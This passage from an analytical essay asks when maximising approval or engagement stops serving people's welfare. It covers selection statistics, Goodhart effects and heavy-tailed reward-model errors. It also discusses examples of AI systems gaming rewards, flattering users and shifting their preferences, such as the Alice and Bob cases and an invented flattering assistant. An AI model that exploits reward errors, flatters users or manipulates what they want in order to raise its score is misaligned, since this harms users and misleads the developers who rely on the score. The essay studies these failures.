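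People's wants also change because they learn. Elster discusses a farm worker who is reluctant to move to the city but prefers it once he lives there. If he has learned what city life is like, his new preference is better informed and deserves more weight. If he has only got used to it, moving back would restore his old preference, and neither preference helps much in deciding where he should live. Elster treats reversibility as a sign of mere habit, but warns that it is not a strict test, because some addictions are also irreversible.

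In a 2009 article, Donald Bruckner argued that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that the test is whether the person endorses the preference on appropriate reflection. A pianist who injures a hand and comes to love teaching could well pass. The fox would probably fail, since he would take the grapes if somebody lowered the branch. The test is less reassuring for the widows, because their reflection may be shaped by the same low expectations as their answers.

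Heathwood imagines a faster way to adapt people. A billionaire offers you a life in another city, with a career and friends that do not appeal to you at all. You would never see your family or present friends again. The offer includes a pill that gradually makes you want the new life and stop missing the old one. Heathwood would refuse, but he thinks the new life would be better for him, because it would satisfy far more of the desires he would have in it.

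He doesn't judge by present desires because people can be too timid in what they want. Someone who would rather stick to their usual dull meals might love an unfamiliar cuisine if they tried it, and it seems wrong to say the dull meals are better for them. But if the new desires are the ones that count, then on this theory an optimiser can make L and G agree by changing the person. Most people who heard about the pill would still think something had gone wrong.

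### Choosing against one's own interest

Sen had a more basic objection to inferring welfare from choices. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he criticised economists for using a single preference ordering to represent a person's choices, interests, welfare and idea of what they should do. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his alternative, in which a choice may be a compromise between several considerations and "personal welfare may be just one".

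Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes you sick, your concern is sympathy, and you will feel better when the torture stops. If hearing about it makes you no worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, your concern is commitment. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that the difference lies in the person's reason for acting, not in how much welfare they expect to get. Someone who acts from commitment may benefit, but we can't infer that from their choice.

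Sen tells a story about two boys who find one large apple and one small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large apple. The second boy asks which one he would have taken, and the first boy says the small one. The second boy then sees no reason for the first to complain, since he has the apple he would have picked. But the first boy would have picked it out of politeness, even though he likes the large one better.

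Harsanyi observed that parents who make great sacrifices for their children do so mainly for the children's sake. This causes a problem for his proposal to add up people's informed preferences. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* points out that if a parent's preferences include pure concern for a child's happiness, adding up preferences counts that happiness more than once.

People can prefer what is worse for them without being ignorant or weak-willed. A woman who works nights so that her sister can study may know exactly what she is giving up, endorse the decision for the rest of her life, and still be worse off for it. Careful reflection would confirm her choice without showing that it was good for her.

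### What the claim needs

Someone who rejects the objective list entirely can still expect what people approve of to differ from what is good for them, because one person can give conflicting answers to the same question. For example, an office worker choosing a snack for next Tuesday afternoon may ask for an apple, then take a chocolate bar when the time comes. If both choices are judgements about which snack is better for them, at most one is right. A system that records only the later choice will sometimes be wrong unless that choice is always the right one, which is unlikely because hunger, habit and haste affect what people choose.

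Some conflicts are only apparent. The worker may have tried that chocolate bar over the weekend and learned how good it is. Someone who would choose the better-paid job but expects to be happier in the other one has answered two different questions, one about choice and one about happiness.

The gap disappears only if what is good for a person is whatever they choose at the time. This theory is attractive because, under it, nobody could ever overrule a choice for the chooser's own good. But someone can oppose paternalism without accepting the theory. They might think that people have a right to make their own mistakes, or that others would make worse ones for them.

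The theory implies that Ron does well to take the medicine that does not work, and that the woman on the night shift sacrifices nothing, because whatever she chooses is by definition best for her. Parfit adds that it leads to a contradiction. He could spend an evening at home reading *King Lear* or go to a party, and he would be glad of either choice. If his choice settles which is better, each option is better than the other if he chooses it.

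The theory's worst consequence is that anyone who can change what people choose can change what is good for them. A host could get guests to eat more by cooking better food or by moving the crisps closer, and if choosing something is what makes it good, there would be no difference between the two.

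## Why does selecting harder for approval widen a small gap?

On most theories of welfare, any approval score has some error, though it is probably small for everyday choices. The error tends to grow as the host tries more options, for a statistical reason that would apply even if no guest ate on impulse and nobody tried to manipulate the tally.

### The tallest players are not the best players

Gregory Lewis describes the pattern in an online essay, *Why the tails come apart* (2014). Height helps in basketball, and NBA players average about 6 feet 7 inches, yet thousands of American men taller than that don't play in the NBA. The tennis players with the fastest recorded serves are very good, but not the best of their time.

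Very tall players may lose in agility what they gain in reach. Lewis guesses that such trade-offs are common, but doubts that they explain a pattern that appears almost everywhere. It appears even when a baseball's speed leaving the pitcher's hand is plotted against its speed reaching the batter. The balls that leave the hand fastest are not the fastest on arrival, though nobody thinks that throwing a ball harder makes it arrive more slowly.

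Each option can be plotted as a dot, with its score on the horizontal axis and how much good it does on the vertical axis. If the two are correlated, the dots usually fill a tilted ellipse. A stronger correlation makes the ellipse thinner, but its ends stay rounded unless the correlation is perfect. The dot furthest to the right, which is the option with the top score, is therefore usually a little lower than the highest dot, which is the option that does the most good.

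Selecting harder for approval widens the gap because very good options are much rarer than fairly good ones. Lewis illustrates this with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness. The same arithmetic applies when a snack's score is the sum of how good it is and an error. Suppose the errors vary as much as how good the snacks are, but are unrelated to it, and ten snacks are four standard deviations better than average. By Lewis's rough count, around 500 are then three standard deviations better. The largest error among the ten is about 1.5, which gives that snack a score of 5.5. The largest among the 500 is about 3.0, which gives a score of 6.0. The top score therefore probably goes to a snack from the larger, slightly less good group.

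### The gap in the normal case

If L and G follow a joint normal distribution, we can calculate the gap. Measure each in standard deviations from its own average, and let r be the correlation between them. Then

G = rL + √(1 − r²) × u,

where u is another standard normal quantity, unrelated to L. It stands for everything about a snack's goodness that the score misses.

The host draws N snacks and keeps the one with the highest L. Let m(N) be the average value of the highest of N standard normal draws. The chosen snack then has an average score of m(N). Choosing by L gives the host no information about u, so u still averages zero, and the chosen snack's average G is r × m(N). The gap is the difference between the two:

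L − G = (1 − r) × m(N).

For r = 0.9, this gives:

| Options searched (N) | Average L of the winner | Average G of the winner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.39 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 | 0.49 |

Going from ten options to a million roughly triples the gap, but it also roughly triples G.

There is no exact formula for m(N), but it is never more than √(2 ln N). *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴ as a close approximation for up to 100 million draws. m(N) grows very slowly, so the gap does too.

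A weaker correlation widens the gap much more than a longer search does. With r = 0.4, the rough figure for the Amsterdam snacks, the best of 1,000 options scores 3.24, but its G is only 1.30. That is less than the host gets from the best of ten options when r is 0.9. To match that result with r = 0.4, the host would need to search more than 2,000 options, so a host whose score correlates weakly with G should try to improve the score before searching more options.

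The table gives L and G the same standard deviation. If we instead rescale the score so that it rises by one unit on average for each extra unit of good, the gap roughly doubles and the column for G stays the same.

The chance that the top-scoring option is also the best one falls as the number of options (N) grows. With r = 0.9, it is about 86% for two options, and simulations in the online essay *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* put it at about half for 70. The essay warns against making too much of this, because with enough options the top-scoring one and the best one will differ even at a correlation of 0.9999. A guest has little reason to care whether a snack is the best of a million, as long as it is very good.

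### Regression to the mean and the optimizer's curse

Part of the widening is regression to the mean, in which things that are extreme on one measure tend to be less extreme on a correlated one. If both measures are normally distributed, a snack with score L has an expected G of r × L, where r is the correlation, whether or not anyone searched for it. If r is 0.5, a snack four standard deviations above average in score should be, on average, only two above average in good. Lewis uses these figures but calls the 0.5 an R-squared, which is the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variance, not half, as the essay states.

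Regression to the mean explains why the shortfall grows in proportion to the score. It also works in reverse, so the best snacks tend to have scores less extreme than their quality. It applies however the high score came about, so it doesn't account for the effect of searching, which enters the calculation through m(N).

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that choosing the option with the highest estimate creates a bias even when every estimate is unbiased. In its simplest example, an analyst estimates the value of three options that are all truly worth zero. Each estimate is right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 such options, the average disappointment would be about 2.04. If the analyst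 picked an option before seeing the estimates, there would be no bias.

The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When neighbouring values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. When they are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07. The original paper reported disappointments of 0.22 and 0.00 because of a mistake in the simulation.

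Online companies have this problem when they test many changes to a site and launch the winners. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Meta, explains that companies will overestimate a change's effect on average if they use the same experiment to choose the change and to measure its effect. The paper is about errors in measuring the effect on whatever the company tracks. If the tracked quantity is itself a poor guide to what is good for users, that adds to the error.

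### Inside the top group

The normal case is benign in the sense that Majka and El-Mhamdi give the word, and they calculate how quickly the good rises and the correlation falls. Let a be the variance of G, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them. Among options that score above a high threshold t, the average good is approximately

t × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

which grows as the threshold rises. The correlation between score and good within that group is approximately

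(a + c) × √(a + b + 2c) / (t × √(ab − c²)),

which shrinks towards zero.

Majka and El-Mhamdi state the first result for cases where the good varies more than the error. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the formula only requires a + c to be positive. Since a + c is the covariance between G and L, the average good keeps growing whenever the score and the good are positively correlated to begin with.

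With an overall correlation of 0.9, the exact figures are:

| Options included | Correlation of L and G within the group | Average G |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0 |
| L above 2 (about 1 in 44) | 0.57 | 2.1 |
| L above 3 (about 1 in 740) | 0.48 | 3.0 |
| L above 6 (about 1 in a billion) | 0.30 | 5.5 |

The correlation falls because the scores in a top group are nearly equal. Above a threshold of 3, their standard deviation is only about 0.27, while u varies as much as usual, so most of the differences in G within the group come from u. An equally narrow band of scores in the middle of the range would show the same weak correlation. A researcher who studied only a platform's most-clicked posts could find almost no relation between clicks and value, and wrongly conclude that clicks are useless for telling good posts from bad ones.

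### When the extremes move together

Some pairs of imperfectly correlated measures stay closely matched even at the extremes. The ellipse suggests that such measures diverge there, but data with a different shape may not show this.

Statisticians call this tail dependence. They measure it by finding what share of the options in the top 1% by score are also in the top 1% for good, then repeating this for the top 0.1%, the top 0.01% and so on. If the share settles above zero, the two measures are tail dependent. For a joint normal distribution, the share falls slowly to zero unless the correlation is perfect. With r = 0.9, it is about 54% for the top 1% and about 26% for the top one in a million.

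Stock returns are a standard example of tail dependence. Shares in different industries may move fairly independently in ordinary times, but in a crash they tend to fall together. An analyst who assumed a joint normal distribution would badly underestimate how often they fall together.

The good can also have a heavier tail than the error. Suppose G follows a power law with exponent 3, while the errors follow a normal curve, are independent of G, and are sized so that the correlation is again 0.9. Among a million options, the best one beats the runner-up on average by about a hundred times the typical error. The best option then almost always gets the top score, and the gap is tiny compared with the good. In their summary of results, Majka and El-Mhamdi list this combination, a heavy-tailed goal with an independent light-tailed error, as one where Goodhart's law does not apply.

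This example has the same correlation and the same million options as the last row of the first table, but almost none of the divergence. To predict the gap, we therefore need to know r, N and the shape of the joint distribution far from the middle, where there is little data. A hard search with an imperfect score is a good way to find the best options if a few are vastly better than the rest, but a poor way if the score's errors are heavy-tailed.

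### Disappointment, missed options and harm

The host can correct for disappointment without changing the menu. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what one knew about such options beforehand. In the normal case, with errors unrelated to the good, this means multiplying each score's distance from the average by

Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e)).

When every option has the same error variance, this shrinks all the scores by the same proportion. The expected gap disappears, but the ranking doesn't change, so the host serves the same snack and the guest gets the same G.

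The correction can change the choice when the host has measured some options more precisely than others. Suppose G has a standard deviation of 1, and one guest's tally has an error with a standard deviation of 1.5. Snack A scored 3 with a single guest. Snack B averaged 2 over nine guests, which reduces the error to 0.5 if the guests' errors are independent. The correction multiplies A's score by about 0.31 and B's by 0.8, which gives expected values of about 0.9 and 1.6, so B is the better choice.

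The variance of the error is hard to know. A host can estimate the random part by repeating the measurement and seeing how much the tallies vary, but this will not reveal a one-sided error like the one in Amsterdam.

Missing a better option (regret) is a separate problem from overestimating the chosen one. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on correcting for selection in randomised experiments, distinguishes the two and finds that the best correction depends on which one the decision-maker cares about. With the three worthless options, the disappointment is 0.85, but the analyst missed no better option. In the normal case, both problems occur. With 1,000 options and r = 0.9, the best available snack has an average G of 3.24 and the one the host serves averages 2.92, so the guest misses out on 0.32.

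Rescaling the scores doesn't recover that 0.32. Some other snack is probably better than the winner, but the host doesn't know which. Lewis makes the same point about charities: the one with the best estimate is unlikely to be the best, but it is still the best bet. Lewis suggests being less confident in the estimate, and perhaps spreading donations across several charities sooner.

Neither drawback makes the guest worse off than a lighter search would have. This holds well beyond the normal case. If higher-scoring options are better on average across the whole range of scores, a larger N can only raise the winner's expected G, because it can only raise the winning score. Expected G can fall only if, in some range of scores, higher-scoring options are worse on average than lower-scoring ones. An imperfect correlation does not by itself create such a range, but heavy-tailed errors can, as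 can errors that are largest where G is smallest.

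## When does more approval bring less good?

Researchers have described at least five ways a higher score can come with less good. The score's errors may have a heavy tail, or they may be largest for the worst options. A system that makes things, instead of choosing among existing options, may also take effort away from what the score leaves out, produce things outside the range where anyone checked the score, or change the person who gives the score.

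### Heavy-tailed errors

Suppose the good a snack does a guest, G, is limited and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the errors are unrelated to G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through this case for power-law errors and for exponential errors, which become rarer by the same factor with each extra unit of size. The table shows the average G of the snacks a host would keep, and adds normal errors for comparison. The power law has an exponent of 2.5, and the overall correlation between score and G is 0.9 in every column.

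| Snacks kept, by score | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 1 in 10 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.52 |

G keeps rising when the errors are normally distributed, stops rising when they are exponential, and falls when they follow a power law. A host who compared score and good across the whole menu would find the same correlation in all three cases.

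Since G cannot exceed 1, a snack can score 10 only if the error is at least 9. A very good snack (G = 0.9) needs an error of 9.1 and a poor one (G = 0.1) needs 9.9. Under the exponential curve, an error of at least 9.1 is about 300 times as likely as one of at least 9.9, so the very good snack is much more likely to score 10. Under the power law, the ratio is only about 1.2, so we can infer almost nothing about how good a snack is from a score of 10.

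*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. If the error is unrelated to the good and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the good, the average good of the options above a cut-off approaches the average of all options as the cut-off rises. If the error's tail instead thins out fast enough and the good has no upper limit, the average good rises without limit.

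In this kind of reversal, the guest loses the gains from moderate selection but does no worse on average than with a random snack.

The point of reversal is hard to predict. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with a correlation of 0.9, keeping fewer than the top 49% of options could already be counterproductive. In the power-law column, that threshold would stop selection too early, since G peaks at about the top tenth. In another of their examples, the error is small compared with the good, and both have power-law tails, but the error's is thicker. Harm then appears only at around the top one in four million.

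### The KL penalty and the tails of reward models

AI developers usually limit over-optimisation with the KL penalty, which discourages a model from straying from its starting behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score while hardly straying from that behaviour.

Suppose, for illustration, that the starting model's errors follow a power law with exponent 2, and one answer in a million has an error above 1,000. Errors above that point average 2,000. If the model learns to give such answers one time in a hundred, its average score rises by about 20, at a KL divergence of only about 0.08. With rarer answers, the same rise takes even less divergence. One answer in a trillion has an error above a million, and giving those once in 100,000 times raises the average score by about 20, at a divergence of about 0.00015. Nearly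 all the answers stay the same, so the average good barely changes.

This would not work if the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1. The starting model would almost never give an answer with an error above 1,000, so a model that did so one time in a hundred would have a divergence from it of about 5,000.

The proof shows that such a model exists, but training may not find it. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence, which may let the good rise too. They are more worried about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed target. Capping the score would prevent the problem but can create another. For example, capped rewards would give a share-trading system no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the cap.

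Kwa and colleagues also checked the tails of two open reward models, a small one from OpenAssistant and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (the pieces of text that language models work with), and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores for random strings could have fitted either kind of tail. They then searched for the strings that Starling would score highest. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of over 13.

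This is decent evidence that these two models did not have the heavy-tailed problem. But both are small by today's standards, and the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. The tests also measured scores, not the errors that the theorems are about.

The error in a score can be heavy-tailed even when the score is not. A five-star rating cannot have a heavy tail, because it stops at five. But if a user gives four stars to advice that ruins them, the error is about as large as the harm. Kwa and colleagues consider this case unusual. El-Mhamdi and Hoang think it may well happen, though they call their discussion somewhat speculative. If they are right, the options with the largest errors are the worst ones.

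### Errors that are largest for the worst options

Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which G cannot go below zero and averages 1. The errors as a whole follow a power law, but an option with a small G tends to have a large error. The top scores therefore go almost entirely to options that do hardly any good. Above a high cut-off m, the average good is roughly

(η/m)^(b − 1),

where η is the smallest possible error and b − 1 is the exponent of the power law. This falls to zero, the lowest value G can take.

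According to the formula, G falls faster when the tail is lighter, which Majka and El-Mhamdi note contrasts with earlier results. The contrast disappears if we measure pressure by the number of options searched. The share of options above the cut-off is also roughly (η/m)^(b − 1), so the average good among the top 1 in N is about 1/N for large N, whatever the exponent. A snack from the top 1 in 1,000 would do a guest about a thousandth as much good as a random snack.

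G can fall even when the errors have no heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues imagine a score that is exactly right for very good and very bad options but noisy for middling ones. In their example, G is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 when G is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Middling options with large positive errors then displace the very good ones at the top. Kwa and colleagues state that G returns to its average of zero in the limit, but this seems to be a mistake. Calculated directly, the average G falls from about 0.74 among the top 37% of options to about 0.3 among the top 2%, then climbs slowly back towards 1 at extreme scores.

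El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the average good of the top scorers can fall without limit as selection becomes stricter. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of G, but its tail gets heavier as G gets worse. A host in this situation could check the tally's average error and spread separately for good, middling and bad snacks and find nothing wrong.

### Competition for a limited resource

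So far the host has only picked from a menu. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a system that changes the world step by step. People care about several things that all draw on a limited resource, but the system's score counts only some of them.

They first prove that if the process settles, everything the score omits ends up at its minimum. If an omitted item were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it and spend the freed resources on something the score includes. They note that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal", since the omitted things may matter little or be acceptable at their minimum.

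One of their examples is a feed with four valuable features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total good is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the score counts only revenue and engagement quality, and no feature can go below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others. A feed that started with 3 of each counted feature and 6 of each uncounted one would see its score rise from 6 to 14.1 while its total good fell from 18 to 14.1.

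A system that optimises an incomplete score often does some good first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system wastes no resources, small increases in the score make people better off as long as the score counts whatever they currently value most per unit of resource. As the counted things become plentiful and the omitted ones scarce, shifting more resources to the counted things does less good, and eventually it does harm.

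*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (NeurIPS 2020) also proves when the loss is certain to become unlimited. An omitted item must be able to fall far enough, and any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. The second condition can hold when each feature brings diminishing returns and becomes harder to increase. The paper's NeurIPS meta-review records a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

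The limited resource can also be time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that should reach a final goal through an intermediate one. If the score gives even a small reward for the intermediate goal, the highest-scoring policy can be to stay there permanently. The final goal gives far more reward, but moving on to it commits the system to a very long time in a state that gives little.

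### An invented example: help and flattery

A small model with invented numbers makes it easier to find the assumption that causes a reversal. Suppose an AI assistant divides its effort between help, h, and flattery, f. Its capability, R, limits how much of the two it can provide:

h² + f² = R².

Users like both, though they like help more. Flattery does them no good, and its harm grows with its square:

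approval = h + 0.2f,

good = h − f².

The assistant gets the most approval by providing one unit of flattery for every five of help, so h is about 0.981R and f about 0.196R. Its approval is then about 1.02R, and the good it does is

0.981R − 0.0385R².

The first column of results below shows this good at several levels of capability. The next column shows it when the harm is f instead of f². In the last column, the harm is f² again, but users notice one hundredth of it and lower their approval by that amount, and the assistant adjusts.

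| Capability R | Good if harm is f² | Good if harm is f | Good if harm is f² and users notice 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 12.7 | 6.25 | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| 25.5 | 0 | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| 30 | −5.2 | 23.5 | 15.8 |

In the original version, good peaks at 6.25 when R is about 12.7, returns to zero near 25.5 and then becomes negative, while approval rises steadily. The assistant always provides the same mix of help and flattery, but doubling the amount doubles the help and quadruples the harm, so good eventually falls.

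If harm is proportional to flattery, there is no reversal. With c units of harm per unit of flattery, good is R × (0.981 − 0.196c), which rises with capability if c is below 5 and falls from the start if c is above 5. So a score can work at first and fail later only if harm grows faster than the benefit. This is plausible for flattery if a few compliments are harmless but constant praise leads someone to put their savings into a bad business. It is less plausible if people soon stop listening to compliments.

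The reversal also depends on users noticing none of the harm. If they notice even 1% of it, the assistant's penalty for flattery grows as fast as the harm, and f never goes above 10 however capable the assistant becomes. Good then keeps rising, though it stays well below the R units that a purely helpful assistant would provide. A score that leaves out most of the harm might therefore still avoid a reversal, provided the part it includes grows along with the rest.

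In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which a fixed goal about outcomes leads a sufficiently capable system to catastrophe. In one of their examples, an AI agent maintains the software for an energy grid. The grid would run as before if the agent did nothing, and random actions would probably cause only small problems, because even getting a code change accepted takes skill. They conclude that the danger comes from competence, and that limiting capability by the right amount would avoid catastrophe and produce valuable results. In the flattery example the right amount is about 12.7, but nobody could find that number from approval alone.

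### Going beyond the range anyone has checked

If the developers had compared approval with good for assistants with R between 0 and 3, they would have found a correlation above 0.999. But good starts to fall at about four times the highest capability in that range.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this kind of failure extremal Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as optimisation that leaves the range where the correlation holds and enters one where things behave very differently. It says this differs from ordinary regression to the mean in the way that extrapolation differs from interpolation. A Bayesian correction works well within familiar data, but it can't correct for a change the data don't contain.

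Something similar happens in animals. Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch biologist who studied animal instincts, described oystercatchers that tried to sit on an artificial egg much larger than their own. Preferring larger eggs probably does a bird no harm among the eggs it normally encounters. The giant egg is a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated version of a natural cue that produces a stronger response than the real thing. Crisps may be a human example, if a taste for salt and fat helped people when both were scarce.

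How much this matters depends on whether the optimiser can reach such extremes. A host who picks from a supermarket's snacks will mostly stay within the range that guests know. A manufacturer who adjusts recipes to increase sales can go outside that range, and so can an AI model that writes answers no human would have written. Unfamiliar options aren't necessarily worse, though. Most medicines would have been far outside anything people had tried before, and some are very good for people.

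### Changing the person

A system can also raise its score by changing what people approve of. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse later requests for unhealthy food. If the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

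In one simple model, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing, which scores zero. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories at first and rates the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. Showing him one in each of three rounds scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and each further round adds another 100. By his original preferences, the same three rounds are worth −300.

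Carroll and colleagues argue that feeds trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) come closest to this objective, because they count each click according to what the user wants at that moment. The system can manipulate users without intending to, because changes in their tastes are among the things that affect its score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a milder version. A user's taste drifts towards whatever a recommendation algorithm has shown them, and the test used to choose between algorithms underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the test score and the true result had a correlation of 0.8. The best true result was 56,539, but the setting with the highest test score had a true result of 986, less than 2% as much. El-Mhamdi and Hoang chose the numbers themselves and don't regard the simulation as compelling evidence about real platforms.

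Carroll and colleagues show that judging a system by what people wanted at the start can lock them into those initial preferences. If someone already believes in conspiracy theories when training begins, the system will keep showing them more. A therapy chatbot could likewise reinforce unhealthy patterns of thought that its user endorsed at first but would later have questioned.

Whether more approval means less good in these cases depends on the theory of welfare. On a simple desire theory like Heathwood's, the converted Bob may be better off, as long as his new beliefs don't frustrate his other desires. If Bob had instead hated running for the first few weeks and then loved it, the numbers could be identical, and most people would be glad of the influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics may not be able to settle which preferences should count. They compare eight ways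 of choosing and find that each either risks unwelcome influence or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

### What a sceptic can grant and deny

Someone could accept all of these theorems and still doubt that any particular product harms its users, because each theorem assumes a condition that may not hold. For example, the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. Users may also notice some of the harm, and developers can change the objective or stop training. Marklund and colleagues say that most examples of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in an objective) in earlier work were benign, and that developers could typically fix them.

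*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that a reversal is nevertheless a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. Human preferences are complex, the paper argues, so the error can grow in many directions that the score does not restrict. Maier, Maier and David therefore think the error is unlikely to still have a thinner tail than the good. Because nobody can tell in advance where the reversal will come, they want a limit on how hard developers optimise such systems.

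They have a good case for caution, but a weaker one for calling reversal the default. They acknowledge that researchers have proved the results only for specific families of distributions, and that nobody can tell beforehand which case applies. That uncertainty isn't evidence for the worst case. Also, heavy-tailed errors that are unrelated to the good would only return people to the average. For people to end up worse off than with no selection, something else has to go wrong, such as errors that grow as the good shrinks, or harm to something the score omits.

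However, the sceptic can't rely on a high correlation or good results so far. The correlation was 0.9 in all three columns of the snack table and above 0.999 in the early tests of the flattering assistant. We would expect good results under light pressure whether or not a reversal is coming.

Researchers need data to tell which condition holds, and each would produce different evidence. Heavy-tailed errors would fill the very top of a ranking with odd items that are no better than average. Competition for a limited resource would steadily reduce things that nobody measures, such as the diversity of a feed. To detect that a system has changed what its users want, researchers would need to know what those people wanted before they started using it.

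## What happened when feeds were ranked by engagement?

Social media companies have collected data of this kind for years, because they rank posts by how likely each user is to engage with them. In April 2023, for example, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, including whether the user would reply to it, retweet it or spend at least two minutes on it (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). The approval score here is some mixture of clicks, replies and time spent. It is much harder to observe how much good the feed does its users, and outside researchers have mostly had to find their own ways to measure it.

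### Two selves and a feed

In the model that Kleinberg and colleagues introduce with the bowl of crisps, a platform can make its users worse off while trying to please them. Each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self, and sees items one at a time. An item is worth v on average to the reflective self, but it takes up time that would be worth W if spent elsewhere.

After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, it gets no value from further items. Each item also appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, and when it does, the user goes straight to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness.

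A session therefore has two parts. The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The user then keeps scrolling for as long as the impulsive self stays hooked, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average and costs W each time. Adding the two parts gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The reflective self can foresee all this, and stays away from the platform if the net value would be negative.

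Suppose W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.8, so the user wants five items and gains 10 from them. The table shows what happens as the platform moves to more moreish content. In the last column, moreish items are also a little better, so v = 3 + 0.8p.

| Moreishness p | Average session length | Net value if only p rises | Net value if v rises too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 | 9.2 |
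| 0.9 | 14 | 1 | 4.6 |

If only p rises, sessions get longer, but their net value to the user falls from the first increase. Sessions reach 15 items when p is about 0.91, where the net value is zero. Any further increase makes the user quit altogether, and engagement drops from its highest level to nothing. If v rises too, the net value rises until p = 0.5 and then falls. The longest sessions, at nearly 19 items, again have a net value of zero.

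The platform's goal in this model is to make its users happy, but it can see only how long they stay. Session length would be a good guide to happiness if p were zero. The platform could also get 15-item sessions by showing content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer, and each of these would be worth 30 to the user. A 15-item session can therefore be worth 30 or nothing, and the platform can't tell which from session length alone.

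### Salad and crisps

A platform's content manifold is the set of combinations of p, q and v that it can choose from. Whether more engagement helps users depends on the shape of this set. Kleinberg and colleagues, who use this term, prove that if the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, then compared with the best content it must either be more moreish, or hold the user's interest for longer but be worth less per item. An example of the second case is a series of long instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

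They also prove that maximising engagement works well when, as with salad, no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. In the example above, if p never exceeded 0.05 and v always lay between 2.9 and 3.1, the user would lose at most about 1.2 out of 10.

A platform could find out which case it is in by asking users, after a session ends, how they feel about it. Satisfaction that rises with session length and then falls would suggest that the content is valuable but too moreish. In the first version of the example, with p = 0.9, sessions of about nine items leave the user best off, and sessions of 22 or more leave them worse off than not opening the app at all. Platforms could also insert reminders to take a break. If every tenth item were a reminder that had no value and no pull, and did not satisfy the user's appetite for content, the average session would shrink from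 14 items to about 10, and its net value would rise from 1 to about 5.

This model contains a reversal, but users never end up worse off on average than if they had stayed away. That limit depends on two doubtful assumptions: that users know how moreish the content is, and that they can leave without losing anything except the content.

### Switching it off

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The researchers then randomly chose some of these users to deactivate, and checked that they did.

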